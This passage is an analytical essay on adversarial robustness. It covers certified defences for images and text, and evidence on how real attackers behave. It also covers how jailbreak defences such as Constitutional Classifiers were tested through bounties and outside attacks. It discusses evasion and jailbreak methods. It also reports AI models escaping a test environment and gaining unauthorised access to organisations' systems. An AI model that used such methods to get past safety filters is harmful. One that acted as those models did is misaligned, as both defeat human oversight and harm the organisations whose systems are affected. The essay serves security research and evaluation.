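The ordinary model does worst on both tests, which fits the prediction by Carlini's group. Moderate training against small perturbations also triples the unforeseen score, so training within the norm ball gives some protection against attacks outside it. But the model trained at radius 32 does worse than the one trained at radius 4 against unforeseen attacks and on unaltered pictures, even though its l∞ score is higher. An l∞ score is therefore useful for spotting very fragile models but unreliable for ranking the better ones.

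Newer defences still face this problem. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) reports that robust models often overfit to a single radius. Hou and Liu trained one network across a range of radii, and it matched or beat a set of specialised networks while needing only 4.6% more parameters. It also worked at radii not used in training. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which cleans images before classifying them, has a reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 65.11% against unseen l₁ attacks and 73.57% against unseen l₂ attacks.

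"Unseen" covers a narrower range of attacks here than it did for Kang's team. These attacks use a new radius or a new distance, but they all stay inside norm balls. The pirate's black border is far outside them. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adds common distortions to attacks under three distances, and acknowledges that its artificial changes still differ from real-world ones. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) tries to replace the distance with a measure meant to separate harmless changes from harmful ones.

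### Certificates for several distances and for text

A test on unforeseen attacks doesn't prove robustness to the next attack, so other researchers have extended certificates to new perturbation sets. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) took an early step by covering several distances at once. One MNIST network in its comparison had a proven error rate of at most 4.4% within an l∞ ball, but the verifier could prove nothing about that network for the l₁ and l₂ balls in the same test.

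Norm balls don't suit text, which varies in length and consists of separate words. *S-GBT* (2026) certifies text classifiers against an attacker who may replace any word with a synonym. It takes synonyms from the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding, a numerical map that places words with similar uses close together. If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight synonyms, the attacker can choose from 9²⁰ sentences, or about 12 billion billion, but none with an added or missing word.

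*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers insertions, deletions and substitutions. It is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes random tokens (words or parts of words) instead of adding noise. A text and its edited version share most of their tokens, so random deletions often reduce both to the same shorter text. Long texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and still be classifiable, so the method adjusts the deletion rate to the text's length.

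Huang's team report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude compared with earlier methods. In a text of 200 tokens, with 50,000 possible tokens for each position, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude amounts to only four or five extra edits, because allowing one more substitution multiplies the number of texts by several million. Even one edit can be too many for a certificate to cover, because inserting "not" may reverse the meaning of a review.

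### Certificates for patches

In a patch attack, the attacker can change everything inside a small region of the picture, as a sticker does, and nothing outside it. PatchCleanser, an established defence, covers parts of the picture with enough different masks that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

1. The system classifies a copy of the picture under each mask. If the labels disagree, it puts every possible second mask on the copies with an unusual label.
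2. If the first mask hides the patch, adding a second mask doesn't change the label.
3. If the first mask misses the patch and the label is wrong, one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the right label. The disagreement exposes the wrong one.

PatchCleanser's guarantee holds for any image that the model labels correctly under every pair of masks. On ImageNet, the method certifies 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image.

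*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% for the same patch size with a single round of masks, placed so that exactly k of them hide any possible patch. If the labels for the masked copies disagree, the system returns the label with exactly k votes, or the most common label if there is none. This rule seems to let some attacks succeed. Suppose there are 36 masks and k is 6. If a patch produces the same wrong label in 29 copies and leaves one extra copy correct, the right label gets seven votes. No label then has exactly six, so the system returns the wrong label because it is the most common. The paper's theorems concern how the masks cover the patch and don't rule out this outcome, so 62.1% is the safer figure.

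Both methods start from an unaltered picture, but a deployed system may receive one that already carries a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that earlier masking methods can never certify a patched version of a certified picture if the patch has changed the underlying model's label. Their method uses up to four masks at a time to work out whether a patch is present and whether another patch could change the recovered label. They tested it on patched versions of 500 ImageNet pictures. Among those that fooled the underlying model, MRCert recovered and certified the right label for 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide, while the earlier method certified none.

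This partly solves the problem of the missing original, since the system can certify an altered picture without the unaltered one. To do so, it assumes that the attacker added at most one patch of limited size. CertMask also assumes a single patch, and requires its size to be known. Both threat models exclude an attacker who uses two stickers or changes every pixel by a single level. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) tested a defence against four patches at once, each covering 1% of an ImageNet picture. The defence kept 46.3% accuracy but provided no certificate.

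## The charge that assumed attackers are too strong

Other critics complain that researchers assume attackers who are too strong. The attacker in a typical paper knows every parameter of the model, or can send it thousands of inputs and read the answers, and people who defend real systems say they seldom face such attackers. The complaint also applies to certificates, although their proofs don't depend on what an attacker knows. A certificate covers every picture in the ball, including any that an attacker could find only with the model's gradient. If a system fails on one input in a billion and its attackers can only guess, the defender may be giving up accuracy to certify the system against inputs that nobody will find.

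### A hundred phishing pages

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples among real attacks. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides for a talk on the paper, they say they found no evidence of a real incident in which an attacker used gradients.

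They then turned to a security company whose software examines screenshots to detect phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the pages they discarded just looked unlike anything in the software's training data.

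The 100 pages relied on simple tricks, and some pages combined several. Of these pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, and 16 left out the company's name. These tricks require no knowledge of the model, and phishers have used similar ones for decades to stop software from reading the text on a page.

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't be certain how the attackers worked, since a blurred logo looks the same whether the attacker arrived at it by guessing or by calculation. Their choice of pages is a bigger weakness, because the analysts would never have seen a phishing page that made the detector as confident in a wrong answer as the altered panda made GoogLeNet. The sample therefore shows that simple tricks are common, but it was poorly suited to finding the most successful attacks.

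### Two contests

In a 2021 contest, contestants attacked seven phishing detectors they couldn't inspect. They had to alter ten phishing pages so that the detectors would pass them, without changing how the pages looked. They could submit any page and see the probability each detector gave. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how many queries they had used.

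| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 |

Query counts, which researchers often use to measure the effort an attack takes, can miss human work. The winning attack used the fewest queries, but the winners were two people who finished on the last day, whereas the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished within 12 days. Both entries relied on the contestants' knowledge of web pages. The fourth team probably automated its attack, which took many more queries but perhaps little human effort.

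The contest is weaker evidence of what criminals would choose. The winners said they first considered training a copy of the detectors, a standard research method that takes many queries, but gave up the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used. The scoring therefore discouraged the kind of attack that critics consider unrealistic, though a criminal who can send queries freely might prefer that kind.

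In a malware contest a year earlier, the winning defence stopped 77% of the malicious programs that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program. They said that simple, known techniques were enough.

### Whole systems and their costs

In another of their case studies, Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook blocks spam. A post must pass four layers of checks. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack. Someone who quickly sends thousands of test pictures to probe the classifier will probably be blocked at the first layer. A blocked spammer doesn't find out which layer was responsible, and sending the same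 post twice can produce different responses.

Few research papers deal with systems like this. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included an experiment on a deployed system. 27% did not mention the cost of an attack or defence, and only three papers gave a figure in dollars.

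They recommend four changes:

- A threat model should state what the attacker knows about and can do to every part of the system, as well as the model itself.
- It should estimate costs for both attacker and defender, including people's time.
- Companies and academics should work together, for example through rewards for reporting flaws or by sharing outlines of real systems.
- Researchers should publish their code, and others should treat any mistakes in it as something to learn from.

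Security companies already think in terms of cost. In an online debate reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, wrote that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common trace, not calculating an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that many researchers are thinking of an attacker who strikes rarely and tries to stay unnoticed, so Berlin and these researchers may both be right.

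### What outsiders can reach

Whether attackers have the access that researchers assume can be checked empirically. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI, 201 of whom answered every question. They compared the respondents' systems with the requirements of six much-studied attacks, which range from tampering with training data to copying a model.

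Every attack was possible against some of the systems, but often only a few. A white-box attack with adversarial examples requires access to the model and the ability to submit inputs. Outsiders had both in 4.1% of cases, and could submit inputs in 34.6%. Attackers could also reach less training data than researchers assume. Only 6.6% of respondents said that their training data was publicly accessible, whereas most papers on corrupting training data let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of it. The 6.6% figure may understate the danger, because some companies that protect their finished datasets had collected part of the data from public sources.

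The survey also asked how many queries outsiders could send. The last column of the table shows how many queries eleven published black-box attacks need.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |

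The other 19.1% didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a middle range that is rare in practice, since most owners allow either very few queries or unlimited queries. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit. The last three rows together show that 24.1% of respondents allow at least 1,000 queries, enough for ten of the eleven attacks. On query numbers alone, the assumption is too generous for most systems but realistic for about a quarter.

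These answers come from the owners of the systems, who may not know every way an attacker could gain access. The sample leans towards Europe and North America, and the team estimates a margin of error of around 6%. The survey also measured opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, and a system can allow unlimited queries for years without anyone misusing them.

### Why many possible attacks don't happen

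Florêncio and Herley offered an economic explanation for such unused opportunities in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They wanted to know why most internet users come to no harm in a given year even though so many neglect security advice. Their answer is that an attacker who targets people in bulk has to make a profit on average. It isn't enough that some of the targets would be profitable:

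success rate × gain per success > cost per target

One of their examples is a bank account that a thief could open by knowing the name of the owner's dog. Suppose this works for one account in 1,000 and each success brings in $2,000, an average of $2 per target. If finding out each dog's name takes $5 worth of work, the thief loses $3 per target. Targeting a million accounts would open 1,000 of them, but the work would cost $5 million and bring in only $2 million.

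The same reasoning explains why attackers blurred logos. Blurring a logo takes almost no effort, so it is worthwhile even if it seldom works. To attack an unfamiliar detector with gradients, an attacker first needs a model to calculate them on, and that extra effort is worthwhile only if the attack succeeds more often or brings in more.

This explanation doesn't cover attackers with a particular target, such as someone willing to spend a week getting into one politician's email. It also doesn't show that everyone can safely drop a defence that nobody is attacking. The attack's average success rate may be low because some people use the defence, and if they all stopped, the attack might become profitable.

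### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, apply this kind of calculation to defenders. They argue that most applications have no immediate need for a robust model, because attacks are rare and robustness lowers accuracy. Their model assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, and that a robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on any others. The two then cost the same when

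p · cₐ · (A − z) = (1 − p) · cₙ · z

Here p is the share of inputs that come from attackers, A is the ordinary model's accuracy and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An error costs cₐ if an attacker caused it and cₙ otherwise. If both kinds cost the same, the equation reduces to z = Ap. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs coming from attackers, a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. This is the threshold Goodfellow proposed, applied to a defence that works perfectly.

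The result depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker's success costs the same as an ordinary error. If it costs ten times as much, the same robust model can lose 8.7 points and still break even. If it costs a hundred times as much, the model can lose almost 48. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad while an honest customer would return the money. But their calculation favors robust models by leaving out the computation needed for training, which they estimate can be 100 to 1,000 times greater for robust training.

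They also rate how realistic each type of attack is for an average company, relying largely on their own judgement. They consider white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access probably has an easier way to do harm. An intruder who can alter a medical scan unnoticed, for example, could more easily change the patient's record. But they rate adversarial examples as realistic when the attacker has limited or minimal knowledge of the model, so their ratings don't fully support their title.

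Raff's team takes its eight case studies mainly from a public list of attacks on AI, and recommends robust models in only two of them. In one, researchers examined an antivirus product installed on customers' computers and discovered text that made it treat malicious files as harmless. In the other, a badly configured web service exposed a face-recognition company's code and training data. In the costliest of the eight cases, criminals defrauded a Chinese government tax system of $77 million by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check. There, the team would have required fingerprints or in-person registration instead of a more robust model.

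They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models for other companies' products. They also expect the balance to change, because once a company has blocked the easier attacks, attacking its model will be the easiest option left.

Research on network intrusion detection has reached similar conclusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers can't see a deployed detector's gradients, that the detector doesn't return its outputs to outsiders, and that the measurements it uses depend on one another too closely for an attacker to change them freely. It considers the most practical attack to be blind changes to network traffic, which need no access to the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that modern detectors change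 over time, which earlier reviews overlooked, so an attack that works against one version may fail against the next. Both papers cite Apruzzese and others for the claim that no real attackers use gradients, so their agreement on that point isn't independent evidence.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The oldest reply to the critics is Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a defence may rely on a secret key but not on a secret method. Auguste Kerckhoffs published it in 1883 for military ciphers. An army can replace a stolen key in a day, but it can't easily replace a method that thousands of soldiers have learned.

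Read this way, the principle is advice to designers, not a prediction. It doesn't matter whether today's attackers know the method, because a defence that depends on their ignorance may fail all at once when somebody publishes the method. "The enemy knows the system" is a capability assumption only if someone means it as a statement of fact, and the survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that it is usually false as a general statement.

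The principle leaves room for disagreement about what counts as the key. One reviewer of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* thought it reasonable to claim that a defence withstands attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to offer one that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed, but objected to rejecting papers merely because the attacker in them lacks perfect knowledge.

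Model parameters are a weaker secret than a cryptographic key, although a defender can replace them by retraining. A key is useless to an attacker unless it is exactly right, but an attacker without the exact parameters can still train a similar model and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the defender's model.

### Worst-case analysis

A second reply is that a defense that withstands a strong attacker also withstands weaker ones. One test against a strong attacker can therefore replace many tests against weaker ones, and the result still holds if an attacker later learns more.

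A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands attackers who know less, but one that fails against a white-box attacker may still withstand everyone who lacks the parameters. Calling a system insecure because a white-box attacker succeeds therefore relies on the capability assumption that real attackers will find the same inputs. Herley pointed out that if this assumption is wrong, the defender may never find out.

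The strong attacker must also be able to do everything the weaker one can. An attacker who knows all the model's parameters but has to stay within a small ball around the input knows more than a phisher but has less freedom to change the input. A phisher who knows nothing about the model can still restyle a company's name or remove its logo, and these changes can fall outside the ball. The usual threat model can therefore assume too much knowledge while restricting changes too tightly.

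### Substitute models and Gmail's malware scanner

The critics' case is weaker where attackers can obtain the model or build a good imitation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gmail with Google's permission. Gmail used a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so anyone could have carried out a white-box attack.

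The researchers tested seven common file formats. By changing 13 bytes, they made Magika misidentify 90% of the files, all of which still worked. In one trial, under conditions they had arranged, a malicious PDF passed Gmail's checks and reached another of their accounts.

They then tested how much it would help Google to keep the model's parameters secret. They trained a second version of the model from a different random start and attacked that. When they changed ten bytes, 35% of the resulting files also fooled the original, compared with about 90% when they attacked the original directly. Attackers did much better when they trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Keeping the parameters secret therefore helped, but far less than keeping a cryptographic key secret does. The team later developed a stronger defence, which Google has deployed. Against it,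 even an attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

Many companies may be exposed to substitute models in a similar way. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents said they adapt someone else's model. If that model is public, an attacker can use it too. But Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the data succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

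Nasr and colleagues accept that real attackers rarely use gradients, and explain that there is usually an easier way. Gmail was an exception because disguising malware by other means takes a lot of work, while fooling Magika took only standard techniques. Their test refutes the claim that white-box attacks on major systems are never feasible, but it doesn't show that any criminal has carried one out.

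### Unreported attacks

The lack of recorded attacks may also reflect poor records, since a company has little reason to announce that someone fooled its detector and may not know it happened. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* assembled a database of only 32 security incidents involving AI, and notes that published reports leave out crucial information about the company and the application. Many of the incidents came from neglect of ordinary security practice, which fits the critics' view that attackers choose easy methods. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how easily they would detect an attack, but the answers clustered so evenly around the middle of the scale that the team couldn't use them.

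Apruzzese and colleagues concede at the end of their paper that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet!" They call for forensic methods that could distinguish a calculated attack from a lucky guess. Until such methods exist, the absence of known gradient-based attacks is some evidence against their use where analysts look carefully, as they do with phishing, but little evidence where nobody checks. Still, a supporter of the strong threat model can't attribute every search that finds nothing to secrecy.

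### Cheap expertise

Critics base much of their case on the cost of skilled labour, which AI may reduce. The blog Educated Guesswork argues that existing AI models can already mount sophisticated cyber attacks, and that safeguards won't stop skilled users, who can switch to openly available models. In the example of the dog's name, software that cut the cost of finding each name from $5 to $1 would turn a loss of $3 per target into a profit of $1, even if the bank's security stayed the same.

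The same could happen to attacks on classifiers. Nasr and colleagues point out that writing malware and constructing adversarial examples take different expertise, and an attacker often has only one kind. An AI system could supply the other. But AI also makes the simple tricks easier. An attacker who can produce a thousand varied phishing pages in an hour may have even less reason to calculate a gradient. Easier access to expertise therefore makes attacks in general more likely, but we can't infer from this which method attackers will choose.

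### Evidence that would bear on these assumptions

"Real attackers don't compute gradients" is a limit assumption, so one confirmed case of an attacker computing them would refute it. Most of the replies depend on capability assumptions, which are hard to refute unless they specify an attacker, a budget and a time period. The table lists possible observations that would count for or against each assumption.

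| Capability assumption | Relevant observation |
|---|---|
| Attackers can obtain the parameters | A check of where the company has published, shared or installed the model, and records of thefts |
| Attackers can send enough queries | A trial attack on the live system with its usual limits in force |
| Attacks transfer from substitute models | The success rate of a team with a fixed budget and no access to the real model |
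| AI supplies missing expertise | A comparison of novices with and without AI, attacking the same detector for the same number of days |
| Attackers will use these methods | Careful checks of a random sample of the system's decisions over a stated period |

The Gmail test provided the first and third kinds of evidence for one system. The last kind is the hardest to obtain, but Raff and colleagues recommend that every company collect a version of it by thoroughly checking a random sample of decisions. This gives an upper limit on the share of inputs that come from attackers. If a company checks 3,000 decisions and finds no attack, it can be 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%. With equal costs and 95% accuracy, a robust model would then be worth having only if it reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

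Such a check has an advantage over the study of phishing pages, because a random sample includes decisions the detector was confident about. It works only if the people checking can recognise an attack that fooled the software. It can also miss a rare but enormously damaging attack, and the company would have to repeat it because attackers may change their methods.

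## Stating robustness claims so that they can be refuted

A check of 3,000 decisions can count against a robustness claim only if the claim specifies what the checkers should look for. In *Science of Security*, the slides for a talk on joint work with Herley, Van Oorschot (2018) asks researchers to name the specific attacks a defence is supposed to stop and to list all assumptions.

### The parts of a testable claim

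A testable security claim specifies the system and its version, the inputs an attacker may submit, and the attacker's budget of time, money and attempts. It also includes the period covered, the outcome that counts as failure, and who decides whether it has occurred. If any of these is missing, a defender can explain away a successful attack, for example by saying that it worked only on an old version.

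Some of these parts appear in a July 2026 claim about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter in Anthropic's model Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". A tester could refute this by trying the technique 1,000 times and getting through 100 times. But a rate per attempt means little without a limit on attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

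The phrase "certified robust image filter" has none of these parts. Suppose a company sells such a filter to websites that want to block banned pictures. The table splits the phrase into three testable claims, using invented figures.

| Claim | Testable version | Refuting observation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | In exact arithmetic, network 3.2 gives each of 6,000 listed pictures the same label as every picture within an l₂ distance of 0.5 | A picture within 0.5 of a listed one for which an exact calculation gives another label |
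| Implementation | Program 3.2, on a named processor with named software, gives each listed picture the same label as every 8-bit image within 0.5 | An image file within 0.5 that the program labels differently on that machine |
| Security | From January to June 2027, at most 1% of the banned pictures that users upload will get past program 3.2, if each account may upload 100 pictures a day and two of three outside moderators decide what is banned | A random sample of uploads in which the share that got past is too far above 1% to be due to chance |

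The first two claims need no budget or period, because they cover every picture in the ball however an attacker finds it. Specifying 8-bit images prevents arguments about rounding in the measured distance, because their colour values are whole numbers. A critic can add up the squared changes exactly and check that the total is at most 16,256, the largest whole number below (0.5 × 255)².

The security claim doesn't mention the certificate, so having one is neither necessary nor sufficient for a filter to satisfy the claim. If 25 of the 1,000 banned pictures in a sample got past the filter, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the company would have to withdraw the claim.

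### Anthropic's public tests

Anthropic has publicly tested a defence against a failure condition it had announced in advance. Its Constitutional Classifiers filter a language model's inputs and outputs to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They have no certificate, so the case for them depends on failed attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two tests.

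| | Bounty programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | over 3,000 | about 3,700 |
| Length | two months | one week |
| Failure condition | one jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all ten questions | one jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all eight questions |
| Largest single prize offered | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

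The two results concern different versions of the system. The bounty tested a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and Anthropic revised it before the demonstration opened. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described the earlier work as a bounty programme in which participants found one universal jailbreak. That summary leaves out that the prototype passed its test and that the successful attack came in the demonstration.

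Fixing the failure condition in advance didn't remove the need for judgement. Four participants got past all eight questions in the demonstration. Anthropic ruled that one had used a universal jailbreak, one had used a borderline universal jailbreak, and two had not met the contest's criteria. Anthropic was therefore judging its own product, although it published the rulings and paid the four a total of $55,000. An automated grader decided whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions.

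The choice of failure condition also matters. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. The researchers' own definition of a universal jailbreak, as restated in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), supports his objection because it requires the jailbreak to work consistently on only a *majority* of the target questions in a subject. Someone who got detailed answers to nine of the ten bounty questions could have met that definition without meeting the bounty's failure condition.

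Participant counts also depend on definitions. The demonstration's count of 339 people includes only those who got past at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried it, spending an estimated 10,000 hours or more. One success among 339 people with some skill is a much higher rate than one among 13,960 visitors.

Cunningham and colleagues report later tests that also counted partial successes. An attack was a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight.

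| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Although the bounty turned up no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the bounty's bar for a universal jailbreak.

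AISI notes that the classifiers are designed to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. A developer may reasonably limit a claim this way, as long as the limit is part of the claim from the start. Anthropic's 2025 announcement described the danger in terms of people with basic technical training, but the bounty's failure condition set no limit on contestants' skill.

### What a failed attack campaign shows

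Suppose each attempt at an attack has the same probability p of success, independently of the others. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a run of failures at least 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. This formula gave the 0.1% limit, at 95% confidence, for a company that checks 3,000 decisions and finds no attack.

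It isn't obvious what n should be for the bounty. If the 183 participants were a random sample of attackers, the bound is 3/183, so at most 1.6% of such attackers could have succeeded within the same limits. Among 10,000 attackers, that would be up to about 160, and even one could help others succeed by sharing the method. If n counts hours instead, the bound is one success per 1,000 hours, assuming that successes are equally likely at any time.

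The demonstration suggests that they aren't. All four people who got past every question did so on the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any day, the probability of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, which may partly explain the timing if it attracted more effort. But participants also had to get past earlier questions, and could learn from each failure. An attacker who learns has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so early failures can't put an upper limit on the later success rate. And when a thousand people try the same well-known trick, their failures are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

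The bound also depends on which attacks the tester samples, as an experiment by the research nonprofit FAR.AI shows. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques. One experienced tester then chose another 500 combinations of the same techniques. The team counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects.

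| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expertise raised the success rate 12-fold against Grok and 26-fold against Gemini, the two weaker models. For the two stronger models, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate of random combinations. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so roughly 300,000 combinations could still work. The rule gives no bound for the expert's 500, because they weren't a random sample.

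A grader can also wrongly count successes as failures. In a hand-checked sample, the automated grader used by Timm's team missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed the same share for every combination, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. These misses probably hid few successes against the stronger models, since the human checkers found none among 100 responses from each of two earlier models by the same companies.

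Comparisons based on few successes are also weak. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, one in 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage filter's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced 1.7 on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, there would have been one or none about 12% of the time. The final version may well be more robust, but these counts alone are weak evidence of it.

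### Putting a price on an attack

Apruzzese and others want threat models to include costs, and Timm and colleagues put this into practice by estimating what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. Their estimate multiplies three quantities:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The average cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No combination worked on the other two models, so the team could only estimate a minimum cost. The fewer combinations work, the more an attacker has to try, so an upper limit on the success rate gives a lower limit on the cost. The team is 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200.

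A price is meaningful only if the claim specifies how the attacker spends money. For Grok 4.5 and cyber attacks, dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found gives $24, the figure in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). An attacker who wants only one reliable jailbreak would spend $206 if they screen candidates cheaply before testing them fully, and $954 if they test every candidate fully. The models rank in the same order under each method.

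These prices test a security claim about attackers who use FAR.AI's toolkit as described. The team deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so a cleverer method could cost far less than $14,200. The team also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. FAR.AI says its result for the stronger models "is not a certificate of safety".

### Comparing outcomes

Herley's conditional form of a security claim requires comparing outcomes with and without a defence. Anthropic made this comparison in the laboratory by sending 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts to a model with and without the classifiers. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38%, which could be due to chance.

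This tests the claim that the classifiers improve resistance to a fixed set of prompts. It doesn't test how attackers would respond to the classifiers, but a comparison on a live system could. A website could randomly assign accounts to a certified or an ordinary filter and count the banned pictures that got past each. Suppose the ordinary filter lets through ten in every 100,000 uploads and the certified one lets through five. With 100,000 uploads for each filter, chance could easily produce or hide a difference of five. With a million each, the expected counts of 100 and 50 would be clearly different, but people would have to check two million uploads to get them.

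Attackers can also spoil the comparison by opening new accounts until they get the weaker filter. Even a clear result would not test the mathematical or implementation claims, because the certified filter might do better for reasons unrelated to its certificate, such as different training data.

### Incident reports

We can use reports of real attacks to test assumptions about what attackers do, such as that they stay within a distance of 0.5 from the original picture, if the reports include that picture.

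An absence of reports is much weaker evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during or around such tests. These cases show that failures can go unnoticed in a company's own records until someone has a reason to search, though none was an attack on a classifier.

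Developers never hear about some failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that researchers who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them to developers. Better reporting channels would expose more counterexamples, but they wouldn't reveal a defence's success rate, because nobody reports an attack that failed unnoticed.

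### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers can try attacks that the developer didn't think of or didn't want to try, as the experts who broke the two-stage filter did. Their work tests the security claim, and also the implementation claim if they can run the program themselves. It doesn't cover anything they left out or any later version of the system.

Outside testers aren't always fully independent. Cunningham and colleagues thank both FAR.AI and AISI for testing versions of their system. Developers also get useful criticism this way, so banning such contact would do more harm than good, but testers should disclose it.

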